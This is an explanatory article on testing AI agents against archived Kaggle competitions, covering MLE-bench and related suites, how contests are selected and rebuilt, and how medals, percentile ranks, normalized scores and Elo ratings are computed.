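# Testing AI agents on archived machine learning competitions scored against human leaderboards

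## How machine learning competitions work and why they are used to test AI

In a machine learning competition, entrants train computer models to make predictions from data. The organiser publishes one set of examples with the right answers and a second set without them, then automatically scores and ranks entrants by how well their models predict the missing answers. Companies, universities and research projects run these competitions to get better models than they could build alone. The most widely used platform is Kaggle, a website that Anthony Goldbloom founded in 2010 and Google has owned since 2017.

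Since 2024, AI researchers have used finished competitions to test AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps without a human directing each one. The researchers give an agent the description and data from an old competition, let it work alone for some hours, and then look up where its predictions would have placed among the people who entered at the time. A competition reused this way is called an archived competition, while a live competition is one that people can still enter.

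Preparing data, training models and running experiments make up much of the engineering at AI companies, so an agent that does well in machine learning competitions might be able to help build its own successors. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI assembled 75 archived Kaggle competitions in *MLE-bench* to get an early measure of whether automated engineers could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to keep it safe.

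### One contest from data to final rank

A Kaggle contest starts with a host who has a problem to solve. In one 2019 contest, the task was to decide whether an aerial photo contained a particular species of columnar cactus. The problem came from researchers in Mexico who were building VIGIA, a system for the automatic surveillance of protected natural areas, which first had to recognise the vegetation.

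Entrants received 17,500 labelled photos (cactus or no cactus) as training data and 4,000 unlabelled photos as test data. They typically trained a neural network on the labelled photos, ran it on the others, and submitted a file listing the model's estimated probability that each photo showed a cactus. Kaggle's server held the true labels and used them to compute a single score, called the metric. In this competition the metric was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly picked cactus photo a higher probability than a randomly picked photo without one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

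Hosts choose the metric to fit the problem, and some metrics are more elaborate. In another 2019 contest, which had a first prize of $12,500, competitors predicted the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. The host computed the mean absolute error for each type of interaction, took the logarithm of each error, and averaged the logarithms, so a 1% reduction in error improved the score equally for every type.

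Entrants submit many times. Kaggle often allows up to five submissions a day, and each one comes back with a score and a provisional rank. That feedback creates a problem, since somebody who tries hundreds of variants and keeps whichever scores best may end up with a model that suits those particular test examples and no others. Kaggle's remedy is to divide the test set in two. As Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, explain, the platform shuffles the two parts together and releases the whole set unlabelled, so entrants must predict every example without knowing which part it belongs to. The server scores both parts but shows only one of the two scores while the contest runs. The ranking by that score is the public leaderboard. At the deadline Kaggle reveals the scores on the other part, and these produce the private leaderboard,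 which settles the final order. DrivenData, another competition site, also picks its winners from a private leaderboard, according to an answer in its forum thread *Is there a public and private leaderboard?*

Before the deadline, each entrant nominates a few submissions, usually two, to count for the final ranking. Banachewicz and Massaron, in *The Kaggle Book*, recommend nominating the one with the best public score and the one that did best in the entrant's own tests on held-back training data. The advice guards against a "shake-up", the Kaggle community's word for a reshuffling of ranks when the private scores come out.

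Roelofs and colleagues found little sign that competitors overfit to the public part of the test set in 120 classification competitions. They estimated overfitting from the difference between a submission's private and public loss. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy, and most of the exceptions were competitions with tiny test sets or a non-random split. Ranks can still change a lot when scores barely do, because if hundreds of entrants are nearly tied, chance differences between the two parts of the test set are enough to reorder them. Chan and colleagues saw some submissions that did overfit to the public leaderboard, and they grade agents against the private one.

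Scores in the cactus contest were crowded near the maximum. CLIST's *Standings Aerial Cactus Identification* (2019), a partial record of the result on 8 July, lists a score of 1 for the entry in 117th place. The 768th entry's score rounds to 1.00, the 919th's is 0.98, and the 1,160th's is 0.51, about what guessing would produce. One entrant with a score of 1 made their last submission on 25 March, more than three months before the contest ended. Another entrant's project page, *Aerial Cactus Identification* (2019), gives a final private rank of 149th, in the top 13%. That nearly perfect classifier missed the top 10%, the cutoff for a bronze medal under Kaggle's rules for contests of that size. Rank in a contest this easy mostly reflects differences in the third or fourth decimal place, while in a hard contest it can reflect a real gap in method.

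Kaggle entrants also share their work. They publish notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) for others to copy and extend, trade hints in a discussion forum, and can usually form teams of up to five. Banachewicz and Massaron, who both hold Kaggle's top rank of Grandmaster, urge newcomers to use the forum, where many successful competitors have found ideas that improved their results. Because this sharing speeds everyone up, a final leaderboard records what a community achieved over weeks or months with a common pool of code. After the deadline, many of the best entrants also post their solutions. This helps learners but makes the contest harder to use as a test later, because language models train on text from the public web, which may include those solutions.

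### What an agent receives and what it hands in

An agent consists of a backbone model and a scaffold. The backbone model is a language model, such as GPT-4o, and it only produces text, including code. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the program that prompts the model, runs its code and selects what to try next. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, a summary of MLE-bench for general technical readers, describes a typical loop in which the scaffold prompts the model for a solution, runs the code, has the model write and run a check on it, passes the output back, and repeats.

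The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It reached medal level in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was written for Kaggle-style problems, compared with 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose. This was partly because OpenHands and MLAB tended to finish early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions gave them 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until it ran out of time or reached a cap on the number of attempted solutions. A score therefore reflects the combination of model and scaffold rather than the model alone.

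In an attempt at the archived cactus contest, the agent starts on a machine with a single graphics processor, the data, and a text file containing the contest description from Kaggle's pages. Kaggle often keeps the test labels private even after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the 17,500 labelled photos, which leaves the agent about 14,000 to learn from and some 3,300 to predict. The agent typically looks at the data, writes a training script, runs it, reads the errors, and tries again. Within 24 hours it must save its predictions as submission.csv in a fixed folder, and only that file is scored. The predictions must come from a model the agent trained, so it may not label the photos itself. It also may not look at other people's solutions. Grading code then computes the metric and compares the result with a saved copy of the private leaderboard.

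These conditions differ from those the human entrants faced, in some ways helping the agent and in others hurting it. The agent has one day, while people had weeks or months. It can send its file to a checker any number of times, but the checker reports only whether the format is valid, so the agent never sees a public score and has to estimate its performance by holding back some training data. Without public scores, it also can't use the method that won a contest called Don't Overfit II. Banachewicz and Massaron recount that the winner submitted each variable separately and used the returned scores to work out how much weight to give it. The agent also has no forum or notebooks to consult.

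On the other hand, an agent working in 2024 on a contest from 2013 can use methods developed since then, and its backbone model may have been trained on the winners' write-ups. Chan and colleagues concede in their conference slides that comparisons with the human baselines are "not apples-to-apples". The net effect probably makes agents look better than they are in some contests and worse in others.

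### Why evaluators took to old contests

The most obvious advantage of competitions is that they are easy to score. Judging whether an agent has written a good research paper takes experts, who disagree, whereas a competition comes with a metric and an answer key, so a short program can do the grading. Banachewicz and Massaron connect this to the common task framework, an idea the statistician David Donoho discusses, borrowing from the linguist Mark Liberman. The framework consists of a public dataset with a prediction task, competitors who all attempt it, and a neutral scoring system. Competitions already used this arrangement to compare people, and little about it changes when an agent competes instead.

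An archived competition also comes with hundreds or thousands of human results from people who were competing for prizes or reputation. To get results from skilled people on a new test, an evaluator would have to recruit and pay them, possibly for weeks of work. But the archived results are not a clean sample. The LessWrong post *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Kaggle Competitions*, which proposed a benchmark of this sort, warned that the extremes of a leaderboard probably include cheats and people who barely tried. An agent that beats half the entries has only outperformed half of those who chose to enter, which is a weaker achievement than beating half of all professional data scientists.

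Machine learning competitions also involve longer tasks than many older coding tests, which consist of short problems with short answers. Chan and colleagues estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution to each of their 75 contests, excluding the time the computer spends training. They estimated under two hours for 22 contests, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten for the other 15. Some were substantial projects, such as detecting ink in scans of ancient scrolls or predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. Prizes for the 75 contests totaled about $1.9 million. Researchers also had many contests to choose from, since Kaggle's public records included 5,673 completed competitions in May 2024.

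The main reservation is that a contest host has already done some of the hardest work. Paweł Jankiewicz, a Grandmaster, told Banachewicz and Massaron in an interview that in a day job nobody tells you how to define the modelling problem or which error measure to use. Chan and colleagues grant the same about AI research, where finding the right dataset and metric is often part of the problem. *FML-bench* (2025), a rival suite of eight research tasks, argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines, experiment management and submission formatting may draw attention away from understanding of machine learning itself. This objection is much stronger for a test of scientific insight than for a test of engineering, which consists largely of such chores.

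### From supplied baselines to human rankings

The forerunner of these suites scored agents against starter code, not human rankings. Huang, Vora and colleagues presented a first version at a workshop as *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (2023), and the full paper followed as *MLAgentBench* (2024). It has 13 tasks, some from Kaggle and some from research, ranging from CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, to BabyLM, a recent problem in language modelling. Each task comes with starter code that works, but not well. An agent can read and edit files, run scripts and inspect the output, and it succeeds if its final model improves on the starter code's performance by more than 10%.

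The best agent, which ran on Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of runs on average. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges that may have been released after the models were trained. The results don't show whether this is because the newer tasks were harder or because the models already knew the older ones.

A 10% improvement over a baseline means little unless one knows how good the baseline was, because a weak starting script makes any agent look capable. Researchers still use baselines, in part because many research problems have no human leaderboard. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) scores agents on 48 tasks by whether, and by how much, they improve on published results from research repositories. The average improvement depends on very few tasks. The five highest-scoring tasks supplied between 58% and 98% of all the positive improvement,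 and the median task showed no improvement in six of the eight agent configurations.

Grading AI against human competitors began with small demonstrations. The LessWrong post reports giving ChatGPT the description of a beginners' contest on predicting house prices, running the code it wrote by hand, and pasting the error messages back. The first working submission scored at the 55th percentile of 4,480 entrants. When asked to do better, ChatGPT switched to a different kind of model, added a search over its settings, and reached the 71st percentile. A third attempt did worse. The test showed that the comparison was feasible but little more, because it covered one easy contest and a human ran every script.

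Larger collections followed within the year. In April 2024, the company Weco AI reported that its agent, AIDE, beat more than half of the human competitors on a set of Kaggle contests. DSBench, released that September, included 74 modelling tasks from Kaggle and 466 data-analysis questions, and MLE-bench came out in October. Chan and colleagues, who built MLE-bench, checked Weco AI's figure against their own collection. They found that AIDE, using the models available when Weco AI made its report, would have passed the median human score in only about 10% of the MLE-bench contests. They attributed the difference to having chosen harder contests.

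## How past competitions are chosen and rebuilt as offline tasks

To turn an old contest into an offline task, an evaluator needs the contest description, the data, a scoring program, and a copy of the human leaderboard. Kaggle publishes much of this, but it often withholds the test set answers, and many of its contests would make poor tests of an agent. Evaluators therefore have to select contests and partly rebuild them, and both steps affect what the scores mean.

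### Selecting the 75 contests in MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues started from the 5,673 finished contests listed in Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about activity on Kaggle. They dropped all community competitions, which Kaggle vets less rigorously than its other contests. This left 586, which they screened by hand, keeping 82. Of these, 75 form the benchmark, and the other 7 are a development set for trying out changes to an agent without tuning it to the 75. At least two machine learning engineers from leading AI companies screened each contest in the final set.

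A contest had to meet nine conditions:

- Winning a medal takes machine learning engineering skills that are relevant today.
- The description gives entrants everything they need to solve the problem.
- An evaluator can compute the metric locally, without Kaggle's server.
- The contest has finished.
- People don't use the dataset extensively outside Kaggle.
- The training and test data come from the same distribution, so the evaluator can make a new test set out of the old training data.
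- The final submission is a CSV file, which is a plain-text table.
- Entrants don't have to download data from other websites.
- The dataset's licence doesn't restrict its use in the benchmark.

Most of these conditions exist for practical reasons, but together they favour problems with a clear description, well-organised data in one place, and a single number that measures success. The format rule also excludes contests in which entrants submit something other than predictions, such as a program that plays a game.

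The rule about other websites excludes only contests that require outside data, but the benchmark hardly tests whether agents can find more data, as strong human teams often do. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) lists external datasets and synthetic data among the demands of recent contests that its own agent could not meet.

Requiring the same distribution also favours contests in which the test examples resemble the training examples. Some hosts deliberately test entrants on unfamiliar data, such as scans from a hospital not in the training set, because models have to cope with such changes in use. An evaluator who has only the old training data can't easily recreate that difficulty. When the test and training examples are similar, an agent can estimate its score fairly reliably by holding back some of its own data.

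The rule against widely used datasets reduces the risk of contamination, which occurs when the backbone model has been trained on a contest's data or solutions. Chan and colleagues avoided datasets such as MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. In early experiments, they found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows from Kaggle's beginners' contest about the *Titanic* when given the first few. The contests they selected are less famous, but all of them are public, so contamination is still possible.

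### Making a new test set

MLE-bench uses the original test set for a few contests whose test labels are now public, including two about toxic online comments. For most of the others, Chan and colleagues built a new test set from the public training data, as they did with the cactus photos. By default they set aside 10% of that data.

They departed from 10% when it would have made the new test set far too large. A contest on predicting New York taxi fares had about 55 million training examples and 9,914 test examples. A tenth of the training data would have been more than 500 times the size of the original test set, so they took 9,914 examples instead.

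A random split can also make a contest too easy. In a contest on lung disease, the data include repeated measurements of the same patients. If some of a patient's measurements went into the training set and others into the test set, a model could do well by recognising the patient. Chan and colleagues therefore chose some patients and moved all their measurements into the test set. For a contest on predicting what H&M customers would buy next, they used the last seven days of the training period as the test set, because the original contest had also covered the seven days after its training data ended. In another contest, entrants had to fill in a word missing from a sentence. The training sentences were complete, so the team took some for the test set and deleted a random word from each.

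They confirmed that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and that sample and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. They expect scores to be comparable with human ones "especially on average", so scores in individual contests may be less comparable.

Comparisons with the human leaderboard might be inaccurate, one reason being that the agent has less training data than the human entrants had. The loss is slight when the training set shrinks by a tenth, but some contests lose far more. In a contest on detecting whale calls, people trained on four days of recordings, while the agent gets two. The contest on reading ancient scrolls had only three training samples, and the benchmark moves one of them to the test set.

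The new test set may also be much smaller than the old one. A contest on telling icebergs from ships in radar images had 1,604 training images and about 8,424 test images. The reconstructed test set uses 20% of the training images, or about 320. The chance error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a test on 320 images is about five times as noisy as a test on 8,424. The new test set for a contest on kidney tissue has only three samples. When many human scores are close together, this noise can move an agent up or down many places.

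Chan and colleagues also wrote new grading code for each contest, based on the metric in its description, because they could not rely on Kaggle's server. They simplified the "code competitions", in which entrants submit a notebook and Kaggle runs it on data the entrants never see. In MLE-bench the agent receives the test inputs and submits a table of predictions, as in other contests, so it doesn't have to write a program that runs unattended on unseen files. Human entrants often find that requirement a nuisance, but it is also a normal part of an engineer's job.

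Chan and colleagues saved the private leaderboards between May and August 2024. They left the rankings unchanged, so an agent's score on the new test set is ranked against human scores on the old one.

### Complexity levels, cost and the Lite subset

Chan and colleagues sorted the contests into three complexity levels based on their estimates of working time: "Low" for the 22 under two hours, "Medium" for the 38 in between, and "High" for the 15 over ten hours. The estimates assume an engineer working with today's tools, so a contest that took people weeks in 2013 can count as Low. The team expects to revise the levels as tools improve.

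The levels describe how much work a sensible solution takes, not how hard it is to beat the other entrants. OpenAI's o1-preview, running in the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at Low contests, 8.8% at Medium and 10.0% at High. Low contests were clearly easier for it, but its results on Medium and High contests did not differ meaningfully. This may be because long, unusual contests attract fewer strong competitors or have less crowded leaderboards, but Chan and colleagues did not test either explanation.

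The agent's standard machine has 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU). At 24 hours per contest, one pass through the 75 contests takes 1,800 GPU hours. OpenAI, which maintains the benchmark's code, recommends at least three independent runs because agents' results vary a lot between runs, which brings the total to at least 5,400 GPU hours. The language model costs extra. In one pass, o1-preview with AIDE processed 127.5 million tokens (word fragments) of input and generated 15 million. Downloading and preparing the 3.3 terabytes of data takes about two days.

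Few university groups can afford this, so OpenAI suggests a cheaper alternative, MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 Low contests. Its data total 158 GB, including 116 GB from a single skin cancer contest. Lite is easier and also covers a narrower range of tasks. Eight of its contests involve classifying images, but none involves outlining or locating objects in images, or forecasting a time series.

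Kulibaba and colleagues report a correlation of 0.967 between results on Lite and on the full benchmark, so Lite is a reasonable way to tell which of two agents is better overall. It is a poor way to estimate how often an agent would win medals on the full set, because agents win most often on the contests in Lite. Each contest also accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the score in a single pass, so a lead of a few points may be due to one contest.

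### Other ways of choosing contests

Adapting contests by hand limits how many an evaluator can include. DSBench automated the work with a simple template and left out any contest whose data did not fit. Chan and colleagues, who built a rival benchmark, object that this excludes many interesting contests with unusual formats. Their point is hard to dispute, since a template written for one training table and one test table does not fit the contests with lung patients or incomplete sentences. However, anyone can apply a template to new contests with little effort.

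Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) also automated the process in *DSGym*, but they avoided reconstructed test sets. They collected 276 archived Kaggle contests that had closed after 2017 and still accepted submissions. Kaggle scores late submissions against the original hidden labels, so the team could get an official score for an agent's predictions.

Their filters resemble MLE-bench's. They required CSV submissions, a clear description, a working leaderboard and less than 15 GB of data, and they kept overlap with MLE-bench Lite small. Of the 92 remaining contests, 38 are labeled easy, nearly all of them from a Kaggle practice series, and 54 are labeled hard. The labels are fairly loose. The hard group includes serious contests on fraud detection and earthquake prediction, but also Digit Recognizer, a tutorial contest that uses MNIST, the dataset Chan and colleagues gave as an example of what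 to avoid.

Kulibaba and colleagues built Kompete-bench, which also relies on late submissions, after finding that agents won medals less often on Kaggle's real leaderboards than on MLE-bench's reconstructed test sets. They took 15 contests from Lite that still accept submissions and have at most 1 GB of data each, then added 11 contests from 2024 and 2025. The newer contests allow a fairer comparison with people, because the human entrants had almost the same software and methods as the agents. The collection is about 10 GB and fits on an ordinary computer, but it has only 26 contests.

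Late submissions solve the problem of missing labels, but they make the evaluator depend on Kaggle, which can close a contest to new entries at any time. They also limit the choice to contests that still accept them.

For contests about future events, the training data of an agent's backbone model may now include the results, a further problem that no scoring method can fix. DSGym's hard group includes six contests on predicting the results of American college basketball tournaments. The original entrants had to submit before the games took place, but an agent attempting one of these contests now might output the winner from its training data without predicting anything. Another contest in the group involved predicting traffic to Wikipedia pages in the autumn of 2017, which has also since been recorded.

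### Using contests to train agents

Developers can also use a collection of automatically scored tasks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and then adjusts the model to make its higher-scoring attempts more likely. This requires many tasks and a score for each attempt, and archived competitions can supply both.

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *MLE-Dojo* from 68 contests in MLE-bench, 74 in DSBench and 75 that they prepared themselves, which left more than 200 after they removed duplicates. They preferred contests with modest computing needs and middling difficulty that many people had completed, so the suite contains fewer extremes than Kaggle as a whole. They set aside 150 contests for training and 50 for evaluation. Most of the evaluation contests had appeared in earlier benchmarks.

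MLE-Dojo is interactive and gives the agent detailed feedback as it works. The agent can request information about the task, test a piece of code, review its earlier steps, start over, or run a complete solution. After a complete run, it receives a score on the test data and a position on the human leaderboard. That position is also the reward for training. It is more informative than a medal because moving from the 20th percentile to the 40th earns a higher reward, even though neither result would win a medal.

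This feedback is closer to Kaggle's public leaderboard than MLE-bench's format check is. Unlike on Kaggle, the feedback and the final result appear to come from the same test answers. If so, an agent can keep whichever solution happened to suit those answers, so its results are not directly comparable with results from MLE-bench.

The main obstacle to training agents on contests is the time it takes to run their code. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) explain that a language model can write many solutions at once on shared hardware, but each solution needs its own isolated environment and its own GPU time. The compute needed to run them grows in proportion to the number of attempts, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts.

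Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, dealt with this by making the datasets tiny. Their system, SandMLE, starts with 60 "seed" contests, all the Medium, High and development contests in MLE-bench. A set of language-model agents takes the structure of a seed contest, moves it to a new subject, and writes a program that generates artificial data according to a hidden rule. A contest on classifying animal photos might become a task on grading road damage, where the proportion of edge pixels in an image determines the right answer and added blur makes this pattern harder to see.

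The agents also write baseline solutions of increasing quality, whose scores serve as thresholds in place of a human leaderboard. The system discards a task if those scores are in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues produced 848 training tasks this way. Each has 50 to 200 examples, compared with an average of about 4 million in the seed contests. The average time to run a solution fell from 196 seconds to 14.

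SandMLE gives rewards in stages. An attempt can earn up to 0.1 for laying out its reasoning in the required format, 0.3 for producing a valid submission, and the remaining 0.6 for passing thresholds that represent the median score and the three medals. This gives some guidance to models that can't yet win a medal.

Zhou and colleagues kept the 22 Lite contests for testing. In the scaffold used for training, the largest of their three models, Qwen3-30B, won medals in 3 contests before training and 6 afterwards. In a different scaffold, AIRA, it went from 4 to 6, but in AIDE it stayed at 3. Training on artificial data seems to have helped the model in real contests, though the counts are small and the benefit depends on the scaffold.

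Yang and colleagues instead replaced most of the runs with predictions from a second language model, which reads the agent's solution and estimates its score. About a tenth of the groups of attempts still run, and the system uses those results to correct the predictions. Training became three to four times faster, but skipping runs also introduces errors because most solutions are never tested.

### Keeping training and test contests apart

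Anyone who trains an agent on some contests and tests it on others has to decide which contests count as separate. Excluding the test contests from training by name may not be enough, because Kaggle contests often come in series, and entrants in one edition reuse solutions published by the winners of the previous one.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two contests on solving mathematical olympiad problems with AI. The second built on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winning solution. An agent that studied the second contest would therefore start the first with part of the winning solution, even if its developers had removed everything labeled with the first contest's name.

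Jin and colleagues' suite, MLE-InsightBench, tests whether written advice from some contests helps an agent in others, so it strictly separates contests by whether one could have influenced another. They began with contests from 2020 or later that used Python, had downloadable data, and had a gold-medal solution that used only the contest's own data. The last condition favours self-contained problems even more strongly than MLE-bench's rules do. From the 191 contests that qualified, they removed 18 that did not involve training a model, such as optimisation puzzles, and 13 more for reasons such as missing write-ups, which left 160.

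Next they sorted the contests into subject areas with a text-embedding model, which converts descriptions into numbers that can be compared for similarity. After some manual corrections, they had 12 areas, including medical images, finance, and a group for contests that fitted nowhere else. They held out one contest from each area as a test and used the other 148 as sources of advice. No source may be a contest that the test contest in its area could have influenced, either as a later edition or through reused solutions. Earlier editions are allowed, since a human entrant could have studied those too.

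The team did not use a date cutoff, though it would have been easier to apply, because the newest contest in an area was sometimes unsuitable as a test, and a cutoff would then have thrown away useful sources. To keep costs down, the team tested only on contests whose winning solutions ran quickly. The typical collected solution for a test contest takes at most 25.5 minutes, so the suite provides little evidence about problems that need long training runs. Three of the test contests are code competitions, in which the agent's program has to run on hidden inputs that the grader supplies only at the end. In this respect, the suite is more faithful to Kaggle than MLE-bench is.

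Advice drawn from related contests raised the agent's average score from 0.30 to 0.68, over six runs on each of the 12 test contests. On this scale, 0 is the worst result on a task and 1 the best among the main experimental conditions. All the advice came from permitted sources. An agent that had seen later editions of the same contests might have gained more, and an evaluator who checked only contest names would have missed the overlap.

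By this standard, Zhou and colleagues' division is not entirely clean. Their seeds include a 2021 contest on diagnosing plant diseases from leaf photos, and the Lite contests they tested on include the 2020 edition. The risk is probably small here, because SandMLE changes the subject and generates new data. It would be greater for a developer who trained an agent directly on the 2021 contest and its published solutions.

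## How medals, percentile ranks and normalized scores are computed

Evaluators have to convert raw scores to a common scale to summarize an agent's performance across contests, because an average of the raw scores would be meaningless. For example, the taxi-fare contest measures error in dollars, so lower is better, while the best possible score in the cactus contest is 1. Evaluators use medals, ranks, rescaled scores and head-to-head ratings, and the choice of method can change which agent does best.

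### Kaggle's medal table

Kaggle awards medals by final rank, with cutoffs that depend on the number of teams. Chan and colleagues built the same cutoffs into MLE-bench:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 1 for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 1 for every 500 teams |

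In a contest with 90 teams, gold goes down to 9th place and bronze to 36th, so the last bronze medallist has beaten 60% of the field. In a contest with 1,200 teams, gold goes down to 12th place and bronze to 120th, so the last bronze medallist has beaten 90% of the field. Gold in the small contest therefore requires about the same percentile as bronze in the large one. Between 250 and 1,000 teams, bronze goes down to 100th place, so the share of teams that win a medal falls gradually from 40% to 10%.

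Chan and colleagues explain that the cutoffs vary so that a medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every contest. That works if the extra teams in a big contest are mostly weak, which seems plausible because popular contests attract beginners. But the cutoffs in the table don't depend on how strong the teams actually were.

The medal rate is the share of attempts that reach at least bronze, and an attempt without a valid submission counts as a miss. Some papers also report pass@k, the share of contests in which at least one of k attempts wins a medal. Kaggle gives no medals in some contests, but MLE-bench applies the medal thresholds to all 75 of its contests. Human entrants had less reason to spend weeks on a contest that offered no medal, so the thresholds in those contests may be easier to reach.

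Ties at the top cause odd results. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLE-World* that 150 of the 1,221 teams in the cactus contest had a perfect score of 1. The cutoffs for bronze, silver and gold are therefore all exactly 1. An agent that scores 1 wins gold, even though only 12 places carry gold, while one that scores 0.99996 wins no medal despite beating about 88% of the field. The entrant who finished 149th, outside the top 10%, probably had a perfect score too, so an agent that matched that entry would win gold.

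The score gap between medals also varies widely. *MLZero* (2025) lists the scores needed for each medal in several MLE-bench contests. In one of the toxic comment contests, which had 4,539 teams, bronze required a score of 0.9864, silver 0.9867 and gold 0.9874. In a contest on predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, bronze required 0.6921, silver 0.7648 and gold 0.9791. An agent could improve from 0.77 to 0.97 in the pizza contest and still have a silver medal, while an improvement of 0.001 in the toxic comment contest can move it from bronze to gold.

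### Rank as a percentage

Rank gives credit for progress that doesn't cross a medal cutoff. If a submission would have come in position R among N entries, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, compute its percentile rank as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

First place gives 100 and last place gives 0. Qiang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the HumanRank score in MLE-Dojo. With p as the position, it is

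HumanRank = 1 − p / N

They compute this separately for the public and private leaderboards and average the two. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) multiplies 1 − p/N by 100 and calls the result "Exceeds % of Human". *MLEvolve* (2026) uses a "beat ratio", the average percentage of human competitors the agent surpasses.

The formulas give noticeably different results only on short leaderboards. For 19th place among 37 teams, P is 50 and HumanRank is 0.486. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, an article from the competition site DrivenData, Clark puts the same finish at the 51st percentile.

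The above-median rate is a cruder alternative that measures the share of attempts that beat half of the human entries. It works like a medal with a lower cutoff, so it can show progress by weak agents, but it treats 51st and 99th percentile finishes alike.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report medal rates but prefer percentile rank for their own analysis. They argue that it captures small differences, uses the whole range of performance, and avoids the noise from scores close to a medal cutoff. They also caution that each percentile point is harder to gain near the top, where the remaining competitors are strongest.

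One weakness of percentile ranks is that they change sharply where many human scores are close together. In a contest on converting written English to its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 put an agent at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th, a difference of 41 percentile points for 2.6 percentage points of accuracy.

Tan and colleagues submitted successive versions of their agent's solutions to Kaggle after the search had finished, and found both crowded and empty stretches of the leaderboards. In one practice contest, the agent rose from 123rd place to 18th when its score increased from 0.87862 to 0.87898. In another, where lower scores are better, versions scoring 0.25063 and 0.24775 both came 880th. The second improvement was much larger as a proportion of the score, but no human team had a score in between.

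Noise in small reconstructed test sets distorts rankings most when many leaderboard scores are close together. Averaging over many contests reduces this effect but does not remove it.

### Rescaling the score itself

A normalized score measures how far an agent has come between two reference points, without counting the teams in between. Chan and colleagues use one in an experiment on contamination, with the sample submission at 0 and the gold-medal cutoff at 1:

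normalized score = (agent − sample) / (gold − sample)

The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both negative. Clark's version, "progress to first", puts DrivenData's starter solution at 0% and the winning entry at 100%:

progress to first = 100 × (agent − starter) / (winner − starter)

The result is negative if the agent does worse than the starter solution. Clark introduced this measure because top scores are bunched together in some contests, while in others a few entrants have an insight that puts them far ahead. It can differ a lot from percentile rank. In one image contest, Claude Opus 4.5's final submission ranked at the 91st percentile but had made only 45% of the progress from the starter solution to first place.

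The main difficulty in normalizing scores is choosing the reference points. If the sample submission in the toxic-comments contest gives every comment the same probability, it scores 0.5. The median human entry scored 0.9808, so it would get 0.99 on Chan and colleagues' scale, nearly the same as gold. If the lower reference point were instead a simple model that scores 0.97, the median entry would get 0.62. Both normalized scores are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much work remains.

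The upper reference point matters just as much. With 0.5 as the lower point again, an entry that just reaches silver in the pizza contest gets only 0.55, because the gold cutoff is so far above the other teams' scores. A silver-medal entry in one contest can therefore count for much less than a median entry in another. When an evaluator averages such scores over many contests, the result depends heavily on how well the leading human teams happened to do.

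It is possible to leave human results out of the formula. *FML-bench*, the suite of research tasks, divides an agent's improvement over the baseline by the full range of the metric:

improvement = max(0, (agent − baseline) / |best possible − worst possible|)

Here *FML-bench* uses the theoretical limits, such as 0 and 1 for accuracy. The scores therefore don't depend on who entered the competition, but gains that are hard to achieve can look small. Going from 0.97 to the gold cutoff in the toxic-comments contest would count as an improvement of less than 0.02. The formula also gives 0 both to an agent that makes the baseline worse and to one that leaves it unchanged.

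*iML* (2026) normalizes scores without using reference entries. It keeps scores that already lie between 0 and 1 and converts an error L to e^(−L), so an error of 0 becomes 1. The converted score can be misleading when the error has units. The gold cutoff in the taxi-fare contest, an error of about $2.83, becomes 0.06, while random guessing in the cactus contest keeps its score of 0.5. If the fares were measured in cents, equally good predictions would score practically zero.

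Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* takes the runs that developers have submitted to OpenAI's repository, keeps only the contests with tabular data, and ranks agents by normalized score instead of medal percentage. Anyone with the raw scores can rerank agents this way, which is a good reason for developers to publish those scores along with the medal rate.

### Ratings from head-to-head results

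Evaluators who mainly want to know which agent is better can compare agents directly. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give each competitor a number and predict results from the difference. In the standard formula, competitor A's expected share of wins against competitor B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model's Elo rating rises when it wins more often than the ratings predict. Qiang and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for eight language models in MLE-Dojo. On the language tasks, GPT-4o had a slightly better average HumanRank than DeepSeek-r1 (30.0% against 28.5%), but its Elo rating was 200 points lower (903 against 1,103). By the standard formula, that gap means DeepSeek-r1 should win about three-quarters of their encounters. Elo doesn't account for the margin of victory, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o did far better on a few tasks and slightly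 worse on most of the others.

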